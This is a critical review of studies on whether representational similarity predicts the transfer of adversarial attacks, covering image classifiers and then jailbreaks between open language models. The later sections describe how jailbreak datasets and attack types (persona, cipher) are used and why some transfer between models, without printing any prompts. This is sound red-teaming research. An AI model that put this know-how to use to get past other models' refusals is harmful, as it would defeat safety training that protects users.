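Σ ‖s(A₍≤l₎(x)) − B₍≤m₎(x)‖²

Direct matching is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. It gives two scores, the hybrid's accuracy and the distance that remains after the fit.

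Task training gives more accurate hybrids than direct matching. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it brought ResNet-20 hybrids close to full accuracy, while direct matching failed badly at several layers. Least squares mostly fits the directions with the highest variance, but B's later layers may depend on other directions. Task training again worked better when the team restricted the connecting layer to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions.

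The training method that gives higher accuracy isn't necessarily the better measure of similarity, though. Suppose B's layer m produces (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs, and its later layers answer "cat" whenever the first number is larger. A stitching layer trained on the task could output (50, −20) for every cat, and the hybrid would classify them all correctly even though B never produces those activations. A stitching layer trained to match B's activations directly would aim for (1, 0).

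*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) found that this happens in practice. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the layer-matching test of Kornblith's team on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) trained on CIFAR-10. They also ran it within single networks, where each layer should match itself. Random guessing would pick the right layer 12.5% of the time for the ResNets and 8.3% for the transformers.

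| Score | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained stitching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Under task-trained stitching, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. *Model Stitching* (2023) had already reported a related oddity, that hybrids feeding a late layer into a much earlier one reached high accuracy.

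To find the cause, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those the layer normally produces. The detector could usually separate the task-trained layer's output from B's own activations almost perfectly, even when the hybrid was highly accurate. When direct matching gave an accurate hybrid, the detector classified the matched activations as normal.

Some layers may be misidentified because their scores are nearly tied. If most hybrids reach almost full accuracy, tiny differences decide which layer comes first. But a score that is close to its maximum for most layers can't rank pairs of networks well either.

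Direct matching did better in another test. Balogh and Jelasity removed more and more directions from a layer and checked whether each score followed the falling accuracy of a linear classifier trained on what was left. Across three datasets and two architectures, Spearman's correlation was 0.86 to 0.92 for the accuracy of directly matched hybrids and 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA.

They still consider task training suitable for showing that two representations are *not* similar, but this holds only if the training went well. Csiszárik's team found that training from random weights sometimes got stuck in a poor solution, so a high penalty is stronger evidence of dissimilarity if training began from the direct match.

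### Networks that stitch well but use different information

A low penalty could still mean that two networks had learned the same things, even if the connecting layer produced odd activations. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this by giving handwritten digits coloured backgrounds and training one network to classify by colour and another by shape. They then stitched the colour network into the shape network, using images in which colour and shape both indicated the class. At every layer they tried, the hybrid was more accurate than the shape network alone.

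The colour network might have passed on information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a front network on plain patches of colour, with no digits, and stitched it into a classifier of grey digits. They also fitted and tested the connecting layer on plain patches. The hybrid classified 100% of the patches correctly, compared with the digit classifier's 99% on its own task.

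A further experiment on ImageNet replaced the front network with random vectors clustered around one random centre per class, and fed these to a ResNet-50 that classifies 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When the vectors entered before the third block, the hybrid put 96.6% of them in the right class. It reached 100% when they entered later, but less than 5% when they entered before the first or second block.

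Linear algebra explains why stitching succeeds at late layers. If a layer of A groups inputs into ten tight clusters whose centres are linearly independent, some linear map sends each centre to a point that B's later layers classify correctly. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, ten centres are nearly always independent. Stitching at such a layer therefore mainly tests whether A separates the classes, which A's accuracy already shows. Smith's team give clustering as the likely cause, and the hybrid's accuracy fell when they added more noise around each centre.

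Stitching did not always succeed, however. A network trained on ImageNet pictures with misleading textures reached only 49.2% when stitched into the ordinary ResNet-50. The experiments with colour patches and noise also go beyond normal practice, because they fit the connecting layer to a task that the end network never learned. The experiment that used both cues doesn't do this, and it is enough to show that a low penalty doesn't imply shared features.

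Direct matching doesn't solve this problem. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a front network on CIFAR-10 images with added pixels whose colour indicated the class. Its accuracy on ordinary images was little better than chance. Yet when it was stitched to an ordinary end network at deep layers, the hybrid's predictions agreed closely with the end network's under every standard method of fitting the connecting layer, including direct matching.

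To fix this, they make a synthetic version of each training image by starting from random noise and adjusting it until layer l of the front network, A, responds almost as it does to the original. They fit the connecting layer on these synthetic images, with B's responses to them as the target, and test the hybrid on real images. Changing the images does no harm if B also responds to each synthetic image almost as it does to the original. Otherwise, the connecting layer learns the wrong targets. With the pixel-trained front network, agreement fell to chance.

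Agreement could also be low because the synthetic images look like noise to B. As a control, Athanasiadis and colleagues fitted the connecting layer on the same images with the correct labels, and the hybrid still did well. But the images never pass through B's early layers in this control, so it doesn't settle the question. They acknowledge that nobody has a true measure of functional similarity to check against.

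### Stitching robust to non-robust networks

All these results are for unattacked images. In the earlier *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) stitched adversarially trained and ordinary ResNet-18s together in all combinations on CIFAR-10 and measured the hybrids' accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

Training the connecting layer on ordinary images preserved clean accuracy at every layer in every combination. Accuracy under attack often fell sharply, but this alone doesn't show that the representations were incompatible. Even when a robust network was stitched to itself, the single linear connecting layer was enough to raise clean accuracy and remove much of the robustness.

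They therefore also trained the connecting layer on adversarial examples, and the results then depended on the pair:

| Front network | End network | Clean accuracy, layer trained on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack, layer trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Kept at every layer | Kept at every layer |
| Ordinary | Robust | Kept at every layer | Partly kept in the first few layers, then lost |
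| Robust | Ordinary | Kept at every layer | Lost in the early layers, kept in the last few |

The last row fits the clustering explanation. By the final layers, a robust front network has sorted attacked images into classes, so an ordinary end network only has to output the class. Balogh and Jelasity found that the last layers were interchangeable even between a CIFAR-10 network and one trained on photographs of house numbers. They place the largest difference between robust and ordinary networks in the middle layers.

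The two accuracies show that the stitching penalty on clean images can miss differences that adversarial examples expose. A robust and an ordinary network can have almost no penalty at any layer, even though most of their layers are incompatible when the hybrid is attacked. With their synthetic images, Athanasiadis's team found differences between such networks even on clean images, and the closest agreement was between robust networks.

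Transfer rates give a similar grouping. Mądry and colleagues found that training a target on PGD examples protected it against adversarial examples from every kind of source they tried, except other PGD-trained networks. A robust and an ordinary network are therefore similar as measured by stitching on clean inputs, but dissimilar as measured by transfer from the ordinary network to the robust one. The comparison is loose because Balogh and Jelasity attacked the stitched network directly instead of testing it on examples made on another network.

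### Measuring both on the same pairs

No published study appears to measure stitching penalties and transfer rates on the same pairs of networks, so the evidence on how they relate is indirect. The closest is *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which compared transfer rates and late hidden states for pairs of MNIST networks with the same design. The hidden states were strongly correlated on both ordinary and adversarial images, however far apart the networks' weights were, and transfer rates were also unrelated to that distance. This suggests that the distance between weights is a poor guide to similarity, but it doesn't show whether pairs with more closely matched hidden states have higher transfer rates.

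A direct test would use a few dozen networks of different designs and training methods, with several seeds of each. For every pair, it would measure the transfer rate and the stitching penalty in both directions, since it isn't obvious which direction of transfer should correspond to which direction of stitching. It would measure the penalty at several depths, using both ways of fitting the connecting layer. Middle layers look the most promising, because late layers stitch well between almost any two accurate networks, which leaves little variation in the penalty to compare with transfer rates.

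Accuracy could create a correlation by itself. An inaccurate front network separates the classes poorly, which raises the penalty, and its accuracy may also go along with how well its adversarial examples transfer. The partial correlation removes the part of the relation that accuracy explains linearly. If T is the transfer rate, S the stitching penalty and a the pair's average accuracy, it is

r(T, S | a) = [r(T, S) − r(T, a) · r(S, a)] / √[(1 − r(T, a)²)(1 − r(S, a)²)]

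Suppose transfer and penalty correlate at −0.60, transfer and accuracy at 0.50, and penalty and accuracy at −0.70. Controlling for accuracy, the correlation between transfer and penalty is −0.25 / 0.62 ≈ −0.40, a third weaker than it first appeared. The significance test should shuffle whole networks, because the pairs are not independent.

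## Transfer rates and representational similarity in image classifiers

Klause and Bunzel made the most direct comparison of transfer rates with CKA in image classifiers. They took 20 convolutional networks from torchvision, a public library of trained models, including AlexNet, SqueezeNet and several versions of VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and RegNet. They attacked each network in 14 ways and tried the altered images on the other 19. They found no consistent relation between CKA and transfer success, but problems with both scores make this weak evidence that none exists.

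### Averaging CKA over layers

For each pair of networks, Klause and Bunzel computed CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other. These layer scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Each pair's overall score, apparently the average of its layer scores, ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The most similar pair was SqueezeNet and MNASNet, two small networks designed for mobile devices, and the least similar was DenseNet-201 and a version of VGG-11.

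Averaging over the whole grid mostly compares layers that need not match. A 50-layer network and a 100-layer network have 5,000 layer pairs between them, but only about 100 are at the same relative depth. The average also depends on network size, since it fell as the difference in the number of layers grew.

To focus on comparable layers, Klause and Bunzel introduced diagonal box similarity (DBS). They draw a straight line across the grid from the two first layers to the two last layers, place a square box around each cell on the line, and average CKA over all the cells in the boxes:

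DBS = (1 / |U|) · Σ |Sᵢⱼ|, summed over the cells (i, j) in U

Here Sᵢⱼ is the CKA between layer i of one network and layer j of the other, and U is the set of cells in at least one box. Very large boxes cover the whole grid and give the ordinary average. Klause and Bunzel tried 19 box sizes and chose 5 after inspecting the results. The scores then ranged from 0.40 to 0.75, and networks from the same family stood out more clearly.

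### Implausible transfer rates

The table shows the average success of the transferred attacks, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets. The last three are black-box attacks, which use only a network's outputs.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46% (19) | 75% (12) |
| FGSM | 64% (22) | 83% (7) |
| Auto Conjugate Gradient | 89% (6) | 89% (5) |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 92% (3) | 93% (3) |
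| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 93% (3) | 93% (3) |
| DeepFool | 92% (3) | not tested |
| Spatial Transformation | 94% (3) | not tested |
| Square Attack | not tested | 94% (3) |
| Boundary Attack | not tested | 94% (3) |

These rates are hard to believe. Direct attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average, so most attacks apparently worked better on other networks than on their source. Targeted PGD and FGSM also transferred better than the untargeted versions, the reverse of the usual order. Klause and Bunzel do not define success, and they give a range of 75% to 92% for untargeted PGD across networks, which is impossible if the mean is 46%.

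In the more recent *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) define both targeted and untargeted success and use 500 images that every network in the comparison classifies correctly. Untargeted PGD examples made on ResNet-50 fooled three newer networks an average of 6.2% of the time with a budget of 16/255, and 2.8% with a budget of 4/255. Targeted examples never produced the chosen label in another network at either budget. The newer networks differ more from ResNet-50 than most of the torchvision networks do, which may explain the low rates but not the reversed order of targeted and untargeted attacks.

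Klause and Bunzel's figures would make more sense if they measured how often the target kept its original label. Untargeted PGD would then have fooled the target 54% of the time and targeted PGD 25%. The Carlini–Wagner attacks and DeepFool, which look for the smallest change that fools the source, would have succeeded 7% or 8% of the time. This reading is a guess, and it can't explain the 87% for direct attacks, because it would mean that those attacks failed on most images.

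If the transfer figures are reversed, some of the paper's conclusions are reversed too. Klause and Bunzel report that larger networks are more vulnerable to transferred attacks, with an average success rate of 87% on the largest RegNet and 68% on SqueezeNet. Their results on whether transfer is related to CKA would be less affected, because subtracting every rate from 100% changes the sign of a correlation but not its size.

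### Correlations for each source network

For each source network and attack, Klause and Bunzel correlated CKA with transfer success across the other 19 networks. They used four correlation coefficients, including Pearson's and Spearman's, and got similar results with each. No attack showed a consistent correlation across all the source networks. CKA was somewhat related to transfer success when the source was AlexNet, a VGG or a DenseNet, but not when it was a ResNet or RegNet. DBS gave higher maximum correlations than CKA but a lower average.

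They report only the absolute values of the correlations, which don't show whether transfer rose or fell with similarity. Network size could make transfer seem to increase as similarity fell, the opposite of what would be expected. With AlexNet as the source, deeper targets would tend to have both lower CKA and higher reported success. Demontis and colleagues had already identified the target's own sensitivity as a separate cause of transfer, and this analysis doesn't control for it.

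CKA also gives each pair of networks one score, whereas transfer has two rates, one in each direction. Wang and Zheng's team found that PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255 fooled an adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, while examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. A symmetric index can't predict both rates, so it would be fairer to compare CKA with their average, as SAT does.

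Wang and Zheng's team compared transfer with the similarity of networks' input gradients. They mapped whether increasing each pixel value would raise a network's loss, lower it or make almost no difference, and then took the cosine similarity between two networks' maps. Adversarially trained networks had maps that focused on the same parts of the image, while the maps of ordinary networks were noisy and not very similar. PGD transferred between the adversarially trained networks 5.8% of the time on average, even though direct attacks on them succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. This supports a link between transfer and shared input sensitivity, but input gradients are weak evidence about the networks' representations.

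### What a narrow range does to a correlation

Klause and Bunzel suspected that some of their high correlations arose because transfer success varied little. With AlexNet as the source, the rates for different targets were within 7 points of each other. But a narrow range usually lowers a correlation. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, discuss a study of 150 adults with diabetes in which waist size and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85. The correlation differed when the researchers divided the patients into bands of body mass index. Each band contains only part of the variation in the index, so the scatter around the trend is larger relative to that variation.

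If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the expected correlation in the narrower sample is

r′ = u · r / √(1 − r² + u² · r²)

where r is the correlation in the full sample and u is the standard deviation of the restricted score in the narrower sample divided by its standard deviation in the full one. Suppose CKA and transfer correlate at 0.80 across a varied set of networks in which CKA has a standard deviation of 0.15. In a sample where it is only 0.05, as in Klause and Bunzel's, the expected correlation is 0.41. With 19 targets, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.46 about one time in twenty, so a strong general relation could easily go unnoticed.

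Sampling error adds to the problem when transfer rates are close together. With 100 test images, a true rate of 93% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, nearly as large as the 3-point spread of most of these attacks. If the errors for different targets were independent, even a perfect relation would produce a correlation of only about 0.53. With 1,000 images, the correlation would be about 0.96.

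Narrow ranges probably don't fully explain the lack of a consistent correlation. Success varied widely for untargeted PGD and FGSM, and DBS had a wider range than the original CKA scores, but neither produced a consistent correlation. The earlier MNIST experiments in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* also covered a narrow range of similarity, because the late hidden states were strongly correlated in every pair.

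Restricting the range of a variable other than the two scores, such as accuracy in Hwang and colleagues' sample, can also be useful.

### Predicting transfer with a decision tree

Although the correlations were inconsistent, Klause and Bunzel report that a decision tree can predict the transfer success rate between two networks from their similarity scores and the number of layers in each. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and predicts the average outcome of the training cases with the same answers. Klause and Bunzel trained the tree on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, where they report that over 90% of its predictions were within 1 percentage point of the true rate.

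The table shows the main results. The last column is the reduction in average squared error compared with always predicting the mean, and a negative number means the tree did worse.

| Attacks | Predictions within 1 point | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 96% | 99% |
| Black-box, untargeted | 74% | 95% |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 91% | 98% |
| Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | 71% | 94% |
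| All low-variation attacks, targeted | 35% | 68% |
| All low-variation attacks, untargeted | 33% | 61% |
| PGD and FGSM, targeted | 4% | −6% |
| PGD and FGSM, untargeted | 1% | −19% |

The claim of over 90% therefore holds only for targeted black-box and Carlini–Wagner attacks, whose success hardly varied. The abstract of the conference version, *Exploring the Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), still makes the claim for all black-box and Carlini–Wagner attacks. For PGD and FGSM, where a prediction would be most useful, the tree predicted less accurately than the mean did.

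Low variation alone doesn't explain the high accuracy. Always predicting the mean would have been within 1 point only about 23% of the time for the targeted black-box attacks and 17% for the Carlini–Wagner attacks. But the tree could have done well without learning anything about similarity. The number of layers probably identifies nearly all 20 networks, and each network is the target in 19 pairs. If success depends mainly on the target, the tree can learn each target's usual rate from the training pairs and predict that rate for the test pairs.

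The way the data were split could also have helped the tree's predictions. The targeted black-box group contains two attacks, Square and Boundary, with the same average success, so each ordered pair of networks appears twice with identical inputs. In a random split, about 80% of test cases have their matching case in the training data, and the tree can often reuse the other attack's result on the same two networks. The targeted Carlini–Wagner group also contains two attacks with equal average success.

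Klause and Bunzel ruled out low variation as the explanation because the tree was much less accurate on all the low-variation attacks together. However, the five targeted attacks in that group include the four that the tree predicted well separately. The fifth, Auto Conjugate Gradient, had an average success rate 4 or 5 points lower than the other four. The tree's inputs don't include the type of attack, so it has to give the same prediction for all five, which is enough to put many predictions outside the 1-point limit.

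Training the tree on layer counts alone would show how much the similarity scores add. A stricter test would be to train the tree without any pair containing a particular network, then predict those pairs. Without such tests, the tree's accuracy is not evidence that CKA predicts transfer.

### Choosing surrogate networks by CKA

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose using CKA to choose source networks for testing a new network's resistance to transferred attacks. Testing every possible source is infeasible, so they recommend using more than two, including at least one with high CKA to the new network and at least one with low CKA. Similar sources should share many of the new network's weaknesses, while dissimilar ones might reveal others. Cox and Bunzel suggest thresholds of about 0.55 for high CKA and 0.35 for low CKA, or 0.70 and 0.45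 for DBS.

Testing with varied sources is sensible, but Cox and Bunzel report no experiment showing that CKA is a good way to choose them. They cite Klause and Bunzel as having demonstrated that CKA is effective for estimating black-box success rates, but Klause and Bunzel concluded that the correlations were neither strong nor consistent across networks and attacks.

The CKA thresholds would also be difficult to use because both are two standard deviations from the mean in Klause and Bunzel's sample. If the scores were normally distributed, only about 2% of pairs would be above 0.55, and a network with 19 possible sources would on average have fewer than one above that threshold. Since CKA fell with the difference in depth, choosing low-CKA sources might mostly mean choosing networks of a very different size. A useful experiment would test whether sources chosen by CKA reveal more successful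 attacks than the same number chosen at random.

### Similarity of individual layers

In the master's thesis *Investigate the Effect of Neural Network Representations on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Huynh (2020) asked whether attacks transfer better when they use a layer of the source network that resembles the layers of the target network. The attack changes an image until its activations at one source layer resemble those of an image from another class. Huynh attacked each layer of small convolutional networks in turn and measured how much the altered images raised the error of larger networks. To score a source layer, Huynh calculated its normalised similarity to each layer of the target, using a method much like linear CKA, and added up the results.

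The prediction held for a three-layer source and a five-layer target trained on MNIST:

| Attacked layer | Total similarity to the target's layers | Increase in the target's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 24.3 points |
| 2 | 4.20 | 30.1 points |
| 3 | 4.32 | 39.4 points |

But greater similarity did not lead to greater transfer between a three-layer source and a VGG-style target trained on CIFAR-10. The most similar layer, with a total similarity of 5.27, gave the smallest increase in error, 12.7 points, while the least similar, with 4.24, gave an increase of 14.2 points.

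In four of the eight combinations of source, target and dataset, the most similar layer was the best one to attack. Choosing a layer at random would be right in 3.5 on average, since five of the sources had two layers and three had three. The deepest layer was the best one in six. Huynh noticed that deeper layers tended to work better, and suggested that they contain features more specific to each class. The experiment is too small to rule out an effect of similarity, but depth explains these results better.

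### How well CKA predicts other behaviour

Larger experiments have compared representational indices with behaviour other than transfer. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a good index should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore those that don't. They collected many representations, used the most accurate one as a reference, and checked whether the distance of the others from it matched the difference in accuracy.

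*ReSi* compares the output probabilities of each pair of networks. This tests behaviour more closely than comparing accuracy, because two networks can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different images. *ReSi*'s prediction tests use ten networks per dataset that differ only in random seed. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations for CKA from both sources. BERT is a family of language models, and a probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's representations.

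| Source | Networks | What varied | Behaviour compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | BERT | Seed and layer | Probe accuracy on film reviews | 0.91 |
| Ding and colleagues | BERT | Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 |
| Ding and colleagues | ResNet-14 | Seed and layer | Probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 | 0.51 |
| Ding and colleagues | ResNet-14 | Seed | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.04 |
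| *ReSi* | ResNet-18 | Seed | Output probabilities on ImageNet images | 0.30 |

The correlation with accuracy on corrupted images is probably the most relevant to transfer, because it relates representations of ordinary images to behaviour on altered ones. It is an average over 100 networks, 14 layers and 19 types of corruption, such as noise and reduced contrast. Orthogonal Procrustes, which did well in most of the other tests, had a correlation of only 0.06. Ding's team suggest that this may be partly due to a smaller spread in accuracy. On the misleading sentence pairs, where the correlation was higher, accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60%.

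CKA also missed some large changes in what a representation contained. Ding and colleagues removed the principal directions of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and compared the result with the original. They had to remove 97% of the directions before CKA showed a larger difference than it did between two random seeds. By then, probe accuracy on a two-class task had fallen from 80% to 63%. In a related test, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with CKA distance from the reference and 0.86 with Procrustes distance.

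*ReSi* also shows how much the results depend on which networks are compared. In its tests on groups of differently trained networks, a score of 1 means that every pair from the same group ranks as more similar than every pair from different groups. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet images, CKA scored 1.00 both for groups trained with different shares of random labels and for groups that relied to different degrees on an artificial shortcut, and 0.90 for groups with different amounts of data augmentation. But CKA had a correlation of only 0.30 with differences in output between seeds.

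CKA ranked eighth of 24 indices for vision in *ReSi*, although it came first for language. *ReSi* recommends Jaccard similarity for vision, a form of nearest-neighbour overlap that divides the number of neighbours two lists share by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. Its correlation with output differences for ResNet-18 was 0.36, slightly higher than CKA's, but with only ten networks the gap may be due to chance. Nearest-neighbour overlap could therefore be linked to transfer even if a study finds no link between CKA and transfer.

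In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues expect a representational difference only when networks behave very differently, so a test of whether CKA correlates with transfer should include such pairs. But if, for example, ordinary and adversarially trained networks differ in both CKA and transfer, the two scores may correlate strongly across the whole sample even if they are unrelated within each group. Researchers should therefore calculate the correlation within each group as well as across all pairs.

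## Transfer rates and representational similarity in language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests. It transfers if it also works on a second such model. Both models receive the same text, just as two image classifiers receive the same altered image. Attacks on a model's internal activations have no such shared input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that these attacks fail to transfer between language models but can transfer between vision-language models whose internal geometries are similar enough.

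### Measuring which jailbreaks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared transfer with nearest-neighbour overlap for 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Their paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, later appeared at the ICLR conference as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

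The team used a fixed set of 10,329 prompts, which apply 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and another language model scored the answers from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A prompt's strength on the source is the average score of its ten answers. It succeeds on the target if at least one of the ten answers scores 0.5 or higher. This standard is generous, because a target with only a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of giving at least one over ten attempts.

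Angell and colleagues measured transfer with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that source strength separates the two groups perfectly, while random scores would give 0.5.

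Suppose four prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on the source, and only the first and third succeed on the target. Pairing each success with each failure gives four pairs, and the success is stronger in every pair except 0.4 with 0.6. AUROC is therefore 3/4, or 0.75.

AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts whether it works on the target, not how often prompts transfer. If only 100 of the 10,329 prompts work on a target, but they are the 100 strongest on the source, AUROC is 1. It therefore removes much of the effect of the target's general sensitivity, which distorts raw transfer rates between image classifiers. But it doesn't remove differences between prompts, so if some jailbreaks work better than others on nearly every model, AUROC will be high even for unrelated pairs. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports one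 such difference, with persona prompts transferring far more often than cipher prompts. A useful baseline would be to predict success on the target from a prompt's average strength on all the other models. Similarity to a particular source matters only if that source predicts success better than this average does.

### Similarity and transfer across twenty models

To measure the similarity of two models, Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), four fifths of the way through the layers. They then compared each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in the two models using Jaccard similarity, the form of neighbour overlap that *ReSi* recommends for vision. They chose the four-fifths depth because it predicted transfer best, which makes the relation between similarity and transfer look somewhat stronger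 than it would at a depth chosen beforehand.

The 20 models make 380 ordered pairs but only 190 distinct points, because overlap is the same in both directions and the team averaged the two AUROC values. Very similar pairs never had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. High similarity may therefore be enough for strong transfer, but it isn't necessary.

The plot shows no very similar pairs with weak transfer, but this could be due to chance, because the team rarely saw an overlap above 0.5. If a tenth of all pairs had weak transfer regardless of similarity, a group of 15 very similar pairs would have about a one in five chance of containing no weak pair. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer and might be a proxy for something else. Pairs from the same family were generally more similar, and such models may share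 training data or descend from one another.

The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which the team took as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the models are that large, so this result comes from 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llamas.

Differences in ability could also explain the tighter relation. A small model may fail to understand a disguised request and give a useless answer, which counts as a failed jailbreak. Two models of similar ability would then fail on the same prompts, whatever their safety training. Huh and colleagues argue that representations become more alike as models become more capable, so ability could affect both transfer rates and representational similarity. Restricting the sample to large models removes some of this variation.

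Computing similarity on harmless prompts keeps the models' refusals out of the similarity score, so any correlation with transfer is more surprising. But a listener at Angell's talk pointed out that one model before and after refusal training would have nearly the same representations and completely different refusals. Most prompts that defeat the trained version should also work on the untrained one, but many that work on the untrained one would fail on the trained one, a difference that no symmetric index could capture.

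### Making models more similar by distillation

To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues made one model more similar to another through distillation. They trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, then tested whether prompts that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher. For harmful requests, the training data contained only the student's own refusals, which were included so that it wouldn't lose its safety training.

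The three teacher–student pairs were Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B, Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.2 3B, and Gemma-2 27B and Qwen-2.5 14B. In the Gemma pair, overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Because Jaccard similarity divides by the number of distinct neighbours, these scores mean the models shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours before distillation and about 59 after. In the other two pairs, overlap rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Overlap rose early in training and then levelled off.

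Transfer also rose in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of prompts and for new attacks made on the student. To measure transfer for the fixed set, the team selected the prompts whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose at every threshold they tried.

The fixed-set result is hard to interpret because distillation doesn't change how well each prompt works on the teacher, only which prompts are selected. Suppose four prompts have success scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 on the teacher. If all four are strong on the student before distillation, their average score on the teacher is 0.5. If only the first two are strong on the student afterwards, the average is 0.8. The student may have become more like the teacher, or it may have become harder to jailbreak in general, perhaps from training on refusals, so that only prompts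 that work on most models remain. Testing the same selected prompts on an unrelated third model would help separate these explanations, because general hardening should raise transfer there too.

The new attacks avoid this problem, but they don't isolate the effect of representation either. Distillation trains the student to produce the teacher's outputs, which also changes the student's representations. The copied behaviour alone could therefore increase transfer, and the rise in overlap could be a side effect. Transfer and overlap didn't follow the same course during training. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

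The overlap scores may also overstate the change in representations. The 10,000 prompts used to measure similarity come from Alpaca, the same collection of 52,000 instructions that the student trained on, so overlap on new prompts might have risen less.

One of the team's controls could help separate the effects of behaviour and representation on transfer. Distilling a Llama model into a smaller Llama hardly changed the overlap between their representations. If transfer rose anyway, copied behaviour would be enough to explain the increase. A more direct test would change the representations while keeping the outputs fixed, as Davari and colleagues did with an image classifier.

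The paper's causal wording varies between versions. The abstract of the first version says only that distillation can increase transferability, but its introduction says that the induced similarity "causally improves" it. The abstract in the ICLR conference listing says that increasing similarity through distillation "causally increases transfer", while the proceedings version says "systematically increases transfer". The last wording fits the evidence best, because the experiment supports a causal effect of distillation on transfer, but not of similarity on its own. The phrase "emerges from shared representations" in the published title still makes the stronger claim.

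### Opposite correlations within and across families

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, used CKA instead of neighbour overlap, and harmful prompts instead of harmless ones. They made 100 attacks on each of 20 models, tried them on the others, and averaged the transfer rates in the two directions for each pair. Their main analysis covers 13 models in three families: six related to Mistral, five in a Llama group, and a third family of Qwen and Yi.

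They also computed representational similarity analysis (RSA), an older index related to CKA, and two others. Variance explained is the share of one model's variation that a linear map from the other can predict. The distance ratio compares how well each model separates harmful from harmless prompts. The table gives Spearman's correlation between each index and the transfer rate.

| Index | Pairs within a family | Pairs across families |
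|---|---|---|
| CKA | +0.91 | −0.34 |
| Variance explained | +0.72 | −0.51 |
| RSA | +0.74 | −0.69 |
| Distance ratio | +0.57 | −0.30 |

Wertheizer and colleagues take the first column as evidence that shared geometry causes transfer. The second column is hard to reconcile with that, since greater similarity there goes with less transfer. Differences in how vulnerable the target models are to attack can produce both the positive and the negative relationship. The averages below, calculated from the team's full table of transfer rates, show how when the pairs are sorted by family.

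| Pair | Number of pairs | RSA | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Mistral models | 15 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 48% |
| Two Llama models | 10 | 0.74 to 0.93 | 8% |
| Qwen and Yi | 1 | 0.79 | 17% |
| Llama with Qwen or Yi | 10 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 8% |
| Mistral with any other family | 42 | 0.08 to 0.14 | 27% |

The first three rows are pairs within a family. Their correlation is positive mostly because Mistral pairs are very similar and easy to jailbreak, while Llama pairs are slightly less similar and much harder to jailbreak. The last two rows are pairs across families. The correlation there is negative because Llama models resemble Qwen and Yi but are hard to jailbreak, while pairs with one Mistral model have little similarity but include one easy target.

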